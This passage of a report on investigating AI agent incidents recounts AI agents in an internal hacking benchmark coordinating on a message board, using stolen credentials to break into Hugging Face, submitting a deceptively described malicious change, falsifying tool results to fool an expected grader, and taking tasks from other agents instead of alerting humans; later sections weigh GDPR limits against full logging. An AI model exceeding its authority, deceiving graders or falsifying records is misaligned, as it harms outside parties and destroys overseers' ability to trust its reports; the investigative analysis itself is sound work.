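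The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see the current time. In tests on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was about nine hours off. The estimates are accurate enough to order the main events of a five-day incident, but sometimes not accurate enough to establish which agent did something first, which the time field in the bank's log would show.

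### False entries in the transcripts

Agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7%. The investigators learned this only on their third visit, because an earlier search for deception had missed it. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts concerned an automated grader, which the agents expected to read the transcripts and check how they had obtained their answers. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but could not rule it out.

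If the agent can interfere with the software that executes its calls, a tool log can't be trusted just because the harness writes it, which is the usual reason for trusting one. A hash chain would only have preserved these false entries.

The chain of thought helped expose the falsification. In several of METR's examples, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the false result had appeared as planned. A search found no evidence that agents had tried to manipulate their reasoning text to fool the grader. The model's writing therefore helped correct the harness's record, the reverse of what an investigator would usually expect.

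OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors read. Both accounts could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received, or if the two organisations examined different runs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

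### AI systems as readers of logs

The three investigators could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, traced messages and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators called the agents "often-unreliable" and could check only part of their work. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

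The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

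GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected one. In a forum discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, commenters asked why METR had not used another company's model or an open-weight one. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, saw the episode as a setback for the idea that people can rely on AI to counter rogue AI.

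Investigators should still use AI readers. METR states that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without them. But their errors matter most for questions about intent, where a sympathetic summary can change the answer. AI readers need the same hand checks as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's lenient AI judge and, where possible, should run on a model unrelated to the one under investigation.

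The public can check even less, because OpenAI limited publication to thirty of the more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning in METR's private report, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the passages whose meaning it was unsure of. A paraphrase is usually enough to show what an agent did next, but it is weaker evidence of why, since a single word can change the apparent reason.

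### What the investigators established

The sequence of main events is well supported. Agents set up the main message board on 8 July, found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and gained access to its servers on 11 July. Many stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Messages on the board match actions in the transcripts, and both agree with Hugging Face's account of when it cut off access. OpenAI also found that credentials its agents had collected were ones Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. Because these records came from two companies, they support the account better than a single company's log would.

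The participation figures are less exact. The count of 700 attackers depends on how GPT-5.6 Sol classified the transcripts. However, the investigators could trace almost any message on the board to a particular agent, so participation was clearly widespread.

Investigators could also largely establish that the agents lacked authority to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and METR found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. One agent refused to join. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. Many agents also received assignments from other agents and may have treated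 them as instructions, although no person had approved those assignments.

These statements are better evidence than the loan agent's "Income appears unstable", because an agent that writes that its own conduct is out of scope is not offering an acceptable justification. They show that the agents had the relevant information before they acted, but they do not fully explain why the agents went ahead.

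### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the benchmark's tasks. METR concludes that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the automated grader worked. Its argument has four steps:

1. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task.
2. They believed that the grader would reject answers obtained in an unintended way.
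3. They therefore needed a way to make their answers look legitimate more than they needed the answers.
4. They thought that Hugging Face might hold information about the grader.

The belief in the second step was false, because OpenAI was not using a grader that read transcripts. An investigator with only the tool log would have seen agents under test searching for benchmark material and would probably have guessed that they wanted the answers. The written reasoning and the messages reveal the mistaken belief, which makes another explanation more likely.

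The evidence for this motive is still tentative. METR used an AI reader to label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts, from a private dataset | 89 |
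| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons overlap heavily, and some agents may have wanted the records in the second row so they could study the grader. When the AI reader assigned each agent one main motive, it chose the grader for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. They also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

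METR and Redwood said in a statement to *Fortune* that learning how to trick the grader was the main reason for the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The report's more cautious wording, that this "seemed" to be the primary motivation, fits the evidence better.

A counterfactual rerun could have tested the motive. Investigators would restart agents from just before they joined the attack, give them reliable information that the grader checked only the answer, and count how many still joined. But METR could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. Restricting access was a reasonable precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it also removed the best means of finding out why.

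### The role of the tasks and of training

OpenAI's report contains more evidence about the conditions that led to the attack. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part. Both patterns support the view, which METR shares, that very hard or impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

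OpenAI also ran something closer to a counterfactual test. It built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's products. This is good evidence that the test setup mattered, but it does not separate the effect of the harness from that of the instructions, or show which consideration led the agents to act as they did in July.

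The effect of training is harder to establish. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from earlier training runs and found cases where models earned rewards after exceeding a task's intended limits. Such behaviour became more common during part of one run that contributed to the main model. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply, although the overall rate stayed roughly constant. OpenAI concludes that training likely made it more apparent to the model that it could use a shared system as a message board.

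That explanation is plausible, but a rise during training does not show that the rewarded episodes caused the behaviour in July. A direct test would be to train the same model without those rewards and compare the two, which would cost far more than rerunning a loan decision. METR's investigation did not cover training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had earlier argued that a full investigation should include checking whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

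### Criticism of the investigation's scope

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July. Platformer notes that this excluded the following week, when agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Forum commenters objected that the investigators could not ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. They also noted that agents had begun coordinating before the period for which METR had most of its evidence. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the system that held an earlier message board.

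Another commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the investigators back. METR's report partly addresses this, stating that METR took no payment apart from the free credits and that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The investigators acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A reply in the forum pointed out that the report had openly placed the question of causes out of scope.

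These replies reasonably defend the findings within the agreed scope, but the objection remains that the company under investigation helped to set that scope. The investigators also depended on OpenAI's cooperation for access to evidence. If it had not invited them back for a third visit, they would have had to rely on transcripts covering about 30% of the activity, and might never have learned about the false entries.

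### Why this was not a test of the AI Act's logging duty

OpenAI's research systems produced these records during internal tests. Article 12 of the AI Act did not require them, because its logging duties have not taken effect and measuring a model's hacking ability is not a listed high-risk use. The case therefore shows what investigators can do with unusually full records, but not what records companies will keep when the law requires them to log only relevant events.

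Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that the main model was a research prototype that it never meant to release. The Commission could answer that the test was no longer confined to a laboratory once it reached another company's production servers, although OpenAI did not intend this. GPT-5.6 Sol complicates the argument because OpenAI also offers it commercially.

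The Commission has begun to look into the matter. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission's AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, the office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

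*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, but *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the decision may slip into January. Any case would fall under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, so it could settle how far the research exemption extends without deciding what Article 12 requires companies to log.

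## Where full logging conflicts with data minimisation

METR's investigators could examine why the agents acted as they did because OpenAI gave them transcripts with the full reasoning text. A bank that kept equally full transcripts of its loan agent's work would store every applicant's form and credit file, and anything the agent found about them online. The GDPR limits how much of this data the bank may keep, and for how long.

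*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) described the problem before language-model agents came into use. Privacy law generally requires organisations to delete personal data soon after using them. But if an automated system turns a traveller away and its operator has kept no log, the traveller may never learn why. For the loan agent, the argument runs as follows:

1. To find out what caused a decision, an investigator needs everything the model saw.
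2. What the model saw includes personal data about the applicant, the bank's staff and third parties.
3. The GDPR allows the bank to keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs them.
4. When the agent runs, nobody knows which parts of the record will matter later.
5. The bank must therefore either keep data it cannot show it needs or risk losing the evidence of causes.

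### What an investigator needs, and whose data it contains

An investigator can settle the sequence of events and most of the authority question with far less than the full context, and the records used for this need very little personal data in them.

Deleting data makes it harder to establish why the model acted, because a rerun with material missing tests a different case. If the bank removes the applicant's postcode to protect them, it can no longer test whether the postcode led to the refusal. Replacing the applicant's phone number with an invented one would probably leave the refusal rate unchanged, but the bank could confirm this only while it still had the original.

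The record contains personal data about the applicant and other people. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warns in its guide *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026) that logs can hold data about an agent's users, the people whose cases it handles, and third parties with no connection to the task. In the loan case, the page about layoffs might name workers who lost their jobs or quote a union representative. If an employee asks the agent about the refusal the next day, the log may identify the employee too.

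The guide describes a further risk when several services share one language model. The model's log collects prompts from all of them, so it can combine information about one person that the services hold separately. The risk is greater when an outside company runs the model, as when a bank rents one. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a log kept to protect personal data also contains that data.

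### What the GDPR allows

| GDPR provision | Rule | Effect on the loan log |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(b), purpose limitation | Organisations must collect data for specified, explicit purposes and not reuse them in incompatible ways | A log kept to explain refusals is not automatically available for training another model |
| Article 5(1)(c), data minimisation | Data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires | Each item in the log needs a purpose |
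| Article 5(1)(e), storage limitation | Organisations may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires | The log needs a deletion date or a rule for setting one |
| Article 6(1)(c), legal obligation | An organisation may process data if EU or national law obliges it to do something that requires them | This may cover logs that the AI Act requires |
| Article 6(1)(f), legitimate interests | An organisation may process data it needs for a legitimate interest, unless the person's interests or rights outweigh it | This may cover a fuller log |
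| Article 9, special categories | Organisations may not process data revealing such things as ethnic origin, health or union membership unless an exception applies | The quoted union representative and some of the model's inferences may need an exception |
| Article 15, access | People can obtain a copy of their personal data | The applicant can ask for their data in the transcript |
| Article 17, erasure | People can have their data erased in certain cases, including when the purpose no longer requires them | The bank must be able to find and delete the applicant's data |

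The Article 17 exceptions that matter most to a bank cover data it needs to comply with a legal obligation and data it needs to bring or defend a legal claim. The legal claims exception can justify keeping the record of a disputed refusal, but it would be hard to justify keeping every application because any of them might end in court.

The choice between the two legal bases in Article 6 also affects the applicant's right to object. People can object to processing that relies on legitimate interests, but not to processing that a legal obligation requires. A bank that overstates what the AI Act requires it to log would therefore deprive applicants of a right they ought to have.

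### Whether the AI Act provides a legal basis

Once the logging duty applies to loan agents in December 2027, it should give banks a legal basis for logging personal data under Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR. Until then, a bank needs another basis, such as an existing duty under financial law or a legitimate interest.

Under Recital 63 of the AI Act, the Act does not provide a legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically says so. The better reading is that the bank's ground for keeping personal data in its logs comes from the GDPR, which accepts obligations in other EU laws as a ground, although a strict reader could conclude that a general duty to log events does not authorise the bank to keep anyone's data. On the better reading, the recital prevents the bank from using the Act to justify processing that the Act does not require.

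The closest official guidance concerns another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms to protect minors. It comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. In September 2026, the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accepted that this broadly worded duty can be a legal basis for processing personal data under Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR. The platform must show that the processing is necessary and proportionate, and it should not rely on that duty alone to check users' ages and then store them permanently.

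By analogy, Article 12 of the AI Act could justify recording the events relevant to its purposes, but not permanently storing everything the agent read. If traceability is read narrowly, the legal basis covers little more than a list of steps. If it is read in light of the Article's purposes, the basis plausibly extends to the form, the credit file and the relevant part of the news page. Neither reading clearly covers the chain of thought or a complete transcript.

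For anything beyond the logging duty, the bank would probably have to rely on legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on this legal basis, adopted in final form on 10 November, set out three conditions:

- The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective".
- No less intrusive method would achieve it just as well.
- The person's interests, rights and freedoms must not outweigh it.

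The bank must assess all three conditions before it starts keeping the data. Answering complaints from refused applicants should meet the first, since such complaints are a normal part of lending, but a vague feeling that the logs might be useful one day would not. The other two conditions are harder to meet for a full transcript. The balancing test depends partly on what people reasonably expect, and an applicant would expect the bank to keep the application form but perhaps not speculative text a model generated about them.

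### Personal data in the reasoning text

The model's written reasoning can contain new claims about the applicant that nobody supplied in the form or the credit file, such as "Income appears unstable." In another run, the model might have written that the applicant's name and postcode suggested a particular ethnic background, or that payments to a clinic suggested an illness.

Article 9 can apply to such a guess. The Court of Justice held in 2022, in a Lithuanian case about declarations of interests, that data can belong to a special category even if they reveal the sensitive fact indirectly. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that the ban on processing such data applies whether or not the information is correct. But a sentence linking a refusal to ethnicity would be among the best evidence of discrimination the bank could have. Article 9 allows the use of such data where a legal claim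 requires it, so automatically deleting the sentence could protect the bank more than the applicant.

The model may also log a wrong inference about an applicant. The applicant has a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but changing the logged text would falsify the record of what the model wrote. The sensible course is to keep the original words, attach the correction, and make sure nobody uses the inference as a fact about the applicant.

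*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025) tested reasoning models as personal agents and found that their reasoning often contained sensitive information about users. Giving the models more room to reason made their final answers more cautious but also put more of this information in their reasoning.

*Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) measures the simplest kind of leak, in which a personal detail marked in the prompt reappears in the model's reasoning or answer despite a policy against repeating it. The study includes leaks to people who later gain access to stored transcripts or logs, which is the risk a bank's archive creates. The method does not count paraphrases or implied information, so it would miss a model's guess about an applicant's health.

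*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests whether agents combine separate fragments of information into a sensitive conclusion. The researchers ran four models on the same 1,000 cases, with reasoning switched off and then on. Averaged across the four models, the final answer leaked a sensitive conclusion in 89.4% of cases without reasoning and 81.4% with it. GLM-5.1 leaked in 82.7% of its answers but 89.8% of its reasoning texts, and some conclusions appeared only in the reasoning. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps a model both draw the conclusion and keep it out of the answer.

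These tests were designed to provoke leaks, so the rates don't measure how often a loan agent would write something sensitive. But the results show that a bank cannot judge how sensitive its logs are from the agent's final messages.

### Chat logs in The New York Times's lawsuit

The copyright case that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI in 2023 gives some support to premise 4, that nobody knows in advance which records will matter. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, notes that the order covered supposedly temporary chats and output for business customers that OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

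The judge wanted to know whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Ordinary deletion can distort the evidence that remains. If people who used ChatGPT to copy articles were more likely to delete their chats, the remaining chats would make copying look rarer than it was.

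The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's ongoing preservation duty as of 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep most of the data it had already preserved. MLex reports an exception for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR recognises only legal obligations under EU or member state law, so a US court order does not in itself qualify.

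The parties also fought over access to older logs. The publishers first sought 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI said that anonymising the smaller set would take about 12 weeks and that 99.99% of the requested chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant chats among the 20 million.

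Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the 20 million logs anyway. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that she considered the sample a small fraction of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, and relevant to issues including damages and fair use. She also cited safeguards for users, including that OpenAI would remove identifying details and only the lawyers would see the chats. Chats without copied articles can also be useful evidence, because they are needed to calculate how often copying occurs. Similarly, a bank checking for discrimination needs records of the applicants it approved as well as those it rejected.

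Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers later asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them. In early November 2026, the court had still not ruled on whether it could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

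Premise 4 is weaker for a loan agent than for a general chatbot. People use ChatGPT for almost anything, but a bank can list the likely disputes about a refusal in advance: wrong data, a misapplied policy, discrimination, or a false explanation. So the bank knows which kinds of record it will need, even though it cannot tell which input caused a particular refusal. The longer a refusal goes undisputed, the less likely anyone is to need its record.

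### Character.AI's bankruptcy sale

A company can also lose control of the records it keeps. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and planned to sell its assets.

*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) describes an objection by the US Trustee, the official who oversees bankruptcy cases. When users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it told them nothing would be shared without explicit permission. But the privacy policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if the business was sold, and the company had updated that policy on 1 July while looking for a buyer. The Trustee asked for earlier versions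 of the policy and for an independent ombudsman to advise the court.

The date of the update matters because US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information only if the privacy policy in force when the company files prohibits the transfer. Character.AI argued that no ombudsman was necessary because its policy allowed the sale. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require one.

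*List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C., opposed the sale of user data. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chats of 2.1 million minors were up for auction on 1 December.

The company kept these chats to run its service, not as audit logs, and the GDPR's purpose limitation would have restricted what a buyer could do with Europeans' data. But a bank's transcripts could also be sold if the company storing them went bankrupt. When a bank weighs its need for a full log against applicants' interests, it should consider who might hold the log later.

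### The case that there is no conflict

The GDPR limits personal data to what the purpose requires, but sets no fixed maximum. One of the bank's purposes comes from the GDPR itself, which entitles applicants to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to them. If the bank cannot give a true explanation without rerunning the decision, the full context is necessary for that purpose. Article 5(1)(c) also requires data to be adequate, so a log with too little data to test an explanation could breach the same rule as a log with too much. On this view, whatever an investigator needs is necessary by definition, and uncertainty about which input mattered is a reason to keep every input.

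This answer is convincing for a disputed refusal, but the bank has to decide what to keep before it knows which refusals will be disputed. Suppose it receives 50,000 applications a year and 300 lead to disputes. Keeping every transcript for years would mean holding 49,700 files from each year that nobody needed for a dispute. Some would help the bank check for discrimination, but a sample might work equally well. The bank could also rerun some decisions soon after making them and keep only the results.

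An applicant's right to an explanation also does not justify keeping everything about other people. A rerun may require the text of the layoffs page, but probably not the real names of the workers in it. Storage limitation would have no effect if organisations could keep data indefinitely to explain any decision that anyone might question.

The conflict is therefore narrower than the original argument suggests. It mainly concerns undisputed decisions, data about other people, and how long the bank keeps data. Once a dispute has begun, the GDPR generally allows the bank to keep the evidence it needs.

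### What regulators advise

The AEPD's guide recommends practices that are hard to combine. It recommends that organisations log only what they need for adequate traceability and security, set strict deletion dates, and adopt a "no log" policy for models shared by several services. But it also recommends recording the information used in all reasoning processes. To make decisions repeatable, it suggests keeping the inputs, the intermediate data in the chain of thought, and the settings that control randomness, which together are nearly everything needed to rerun them.

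The guide partly reconciles these recommendations by separating the logs. The shared model would record only the source and type of each request, while the bank's lending department would keep the content in its own log. This prevents the shared model from accumulating data about everyone, but it does not settle how long the department should keep a complete transcript.

*Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that the Belgian authority reprimanded an organisation in 2022 because its logs held too much information about people's erasure requests. The paper observes that organisations tend to keep all kinds of logs in case they need them to prove compliance. It advises them to keep erased data out of logs, record only what is essential and set an expiry date.

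The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) promised more specific guidelines, to be published jointly with the Commission in 2026, on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. In June, *A view from Brussels* (2026), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that a first draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year.

The GDPR may also change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on proposed amendments. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes. The Council has yet to negotiate with the European Parliament, so banks still have to follow the existing text.

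Some critics expect the amendments to make it harder for people to find out how organisations use their data. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page from the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a European Trade Union Institute study that reaches this conclusion about workers. It notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

### The loan record after six months

Suppose the AI Act's logging duty applies, six months have passed since the refusal, and nobody has disputed it. No other law sets a longer period for these records. The bank's position would be roughly this:

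| Item | Must, may or must not keep | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time and outcome of the refusal | Must, if the appropriate period is longer than six months; otherwise may | The Act sets a minimum, and a credit decision can have effects for much longer |
| Model and harness versions, settings and credit policy | Versions as above; may keep the rest | They contain little or no personal data |
| Application form and credit file | May, for a stated purpose such as answering complaints | The bank needs them to check or rerun the decision |
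| Debt calculation | May, on the same terms | It shows that the applicant passed the debt test |
| Relevant text of the layoffs page | May, on the same terms | The live page may have changed |
| Names of workers on that page | Probably must not | The bank is unlikely to need them |
| "Income appears unstable" | Unsettled | It helps test an explanation, but Article 12 does not clearly require it |
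| Any guess about ethnicity or health | Must not, unless an Article 9 exception applies | A general wish to keep complete logs is not an exception |
| Identity of the employee who questioned the agent | Must not, unless the bank still needs it | It rarely helps explain the refusal |

If the applicant disputes the refusal before the bank deletes the record, the bank should stop the deletion and keep the complete transcript, with restricted access. Article 18 of the GDPR also lets applicants require the bank to keep data it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim. Because they cannot use this right after the data are deleted, the bank should tell refused applicants when it will delete the record.

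The hardest question is how long the bank may keep a transcript that nobody has disputed. The bank could argue for keeping everything until the applicant can no longer sue, which may be years away. A regulator might accept that period for the form and the decision but reject it for the reasoning text and the news page. Any deletion deadline also has to cover the model supplier's copies. If the bank deletes its transcript while the supplier still has the prompts, the applicant's data remain stored, but the bank may no longer be able to use them to explain the refusal.

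## Keeping evidence while holding less personal data

The bank has options between keeping every transcript for years and deleting them all. It can remove details from a record, encrypt it, limit who may read it, or keep the full version for longer only when someone disputes the decision. These methods differ in how well they preserve evidence of sequence, authority, cause and reason.

### Redaction and pseudonymisation

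Redaction removes details or replaces them with a label such as "[NAME]". If the bank redacts the names of laid-off workers from the news page, the log still shows all seven steps and the credit policy the agent loaded. Sequence and authority remain as clear as before, and a rerun would probably give much the same result.

With pseudonymisation, the bank replaces personal details such as postcodes with codes and stores the list linking codes to originals separately. Because the same postcode always gets the same code, analysts can still group records. They might find that the agent refuses 40% of applicants from "AREA-17" and 20% of everyone else. That would be a reason to investigate, but the difference might be explained by lower incomes among applicants from AREA-17.

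The code is a poor substitute for the postcode in a rerun, because a model may associate a real postcode with wealth or ethnicity but would not associate "AREA-17" with either. The rerun would measure the refusal rate for an applicant with a meaningless address, and the bank could not compare it with the rate for the real address. The bank also could not check whether the agent had obeyed a rule against considering postcodes. Restoring the postcode solves both problems, but only while the list exists. If the bank has to destroy the list, it could first record a broad category for each area, such as its income band, and later rerun the decision with another postcode from the same category, though this would give only an approximate answer.

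Pseudonymised records remain personal data for the bank, which can reverse the codes, but may be anonymous for an outside auditor who cannot. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft published for consultation in July, whether data are anonymous can differ from one organisation to another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) traces this approach to the Court of Justice's ruling in EDPS v SRB. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom?* adds that the draft heavily qualifies this approach, and that identifying information must be kept separately, with effective measures to prevent anyone from linking it to the data.

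### Short retention with holds

The bank could also keep complete records for a short period, then delete those not involved in a complaint or incident. Until then, an investigator can use everything the agent saw. If the bank receives 50,000 applications a year and keeps each transcript for six months, it holds about 25,000 at any time, plus any kept because of a complaint or incident. If it kept every transcript for five years, it would hold about 250,000.

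A complaint should stop the deletion of one record, but an incident may require the bank to keep many more. If the bank learns that a new model version refuses too many applicants, it should keep every decision that version made, including the approvals. This method fails when a complaint or pattern is discovered after the deletion date. Keeping the records is also of limited use for rerunning decisions if the supplier has already retired the model.

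Deleting entries can also break a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives two options. The organisation can keep enough hashes to prove that the deleted entries belonged to the log, or it can accept a date before which nobody can check the log as a whole.

### Encryption and destruction of the key

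If the bank encrypts each applicant's record with a separate key, it can later make the record unreadable by destroying that key. Backup copies, which are hard to find and delete one by one, become unreadable too. While the key exists, the record is as useful as an unencrypted one. Afterwards, the bank can read only what it stored unencrypted, such as the time and outcome of each step.

In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues describe, software calculates the key for each event from a master key covering a batch of events. If only an event's key is deleted, the software can recalculate it from the master key. A bank using this design would therefore have to destroy the master key. That makes the whole batch unreadable, so the bank would want a separate batch for each applicant. The researchers present the method as a practical measure and do not claim that it satisfies the GDPR.

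A log can survive the loss of its contents if its hashes do not depend on the readable text. *Right to History* proposes calculating them from the encrypted text, although its software does not yet do this. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, goes further and clears the encrypted contents once the retention period ends. It keeps the row for each decision, marks it as redacted, and adds the redaction to the hash chain as a new event. An auditor can see that someone removed the contents and when, which makes it harder for a bank to delete an embarrassing record without anyone noticing.

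Encrypted personal data is still subject to the GDPR. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), adopted in final form in July, treat it as personal data and warn that any encryption may eventually be broken. Someone may also have copied the key before the bank destroyed it. The data is better protected if the bank also deletes every copy of the encrypted text it can find.

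### Why a hash needs a salt

A hash looks like a safe replacement for personal data because nobody can run the function backwards. But anyone can run it forwards on a guess. Suppose the log contains the hash of the applicant's date of birth:

stored value = H(date of birth)

A century has about 36,500 dates, so an employee with a copy of the log could hash every one in less than a second and see which matches. Postcodes are similarly easy to guess.

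A salt is a long random value that the software adds before hashing:

stored value = H(salt + date of birth)

With a secret 128-bit salt, each date has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts, far too many to try. The resulting hash, called a salted hash commitment, commits the bank to one date without revealing it. The bank can later prove the date by producing it and the salt. Each item needs its own salt, because with a shared salt, two applicants with the same birthday would have the same hash, and anyone who learned the salt could again try all 36,500 dates.

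### Deleting data without breaking the chain

Commitments let the bank keep personal data outside the hash chain and still detect changes to that data. The bank could divide the record of the loan refusal as shown below, where the example hashes are invented and shortened.

| Step | Inside the chain | Outside the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Time; "read application form"; commitment to the postcode, 9f2e | The postcode and its salt |
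| 4 | Time; "web search"; commitment to the page, 4b70 | The page about layoffs and its salt |
| 7 | Time; refusal; confirmation number | Nothing |

Deletion then works as follows:

1. While the bank holds the postcode and its salt, an auditor can hash them together, get 9f2e, and confirm that nobody has changed the postcode since the agent read it.
2. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the postcode and the salt.
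3. The entry for step 2 still contains 9f2e, so its own hash has not changed.
4. The next entry still refers to that hash, and the whole chain passes verification.
5. Nobody can now use 9f2e to find or confirm the postcode.

Committing to smaller items lets a record-keeper delete personal data and still verify what remains. In Kainan and Hershman's format, one hash covers a whole session log, so removing a single name would make the log fail its check, though the format's signed statement about the session would remain. If the bank instead committed separately to each paragraph of the news page, it could delete the one that names the workers and still prove that the rest was genuine.

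*Mandato* (2026) describes a log of tool calls that replaces sensitive arguments with commitments but keeps the outcome, the version of the permissions that applied, and the result of each rule check. The log therefore remains good evidence of whether each call was authorized. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) keeps sensitive records in private storage and publishes only their commitments, which can show that a record existed in a certain form by a certain time.

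Once the data are gone, commitments do not help establish the cause of an action or the reason for it. A rerun needs the original postcode, and neither the commitment 9f2e nor the label AREA-17 can replace it.

### Whether the remaining hash is personal data

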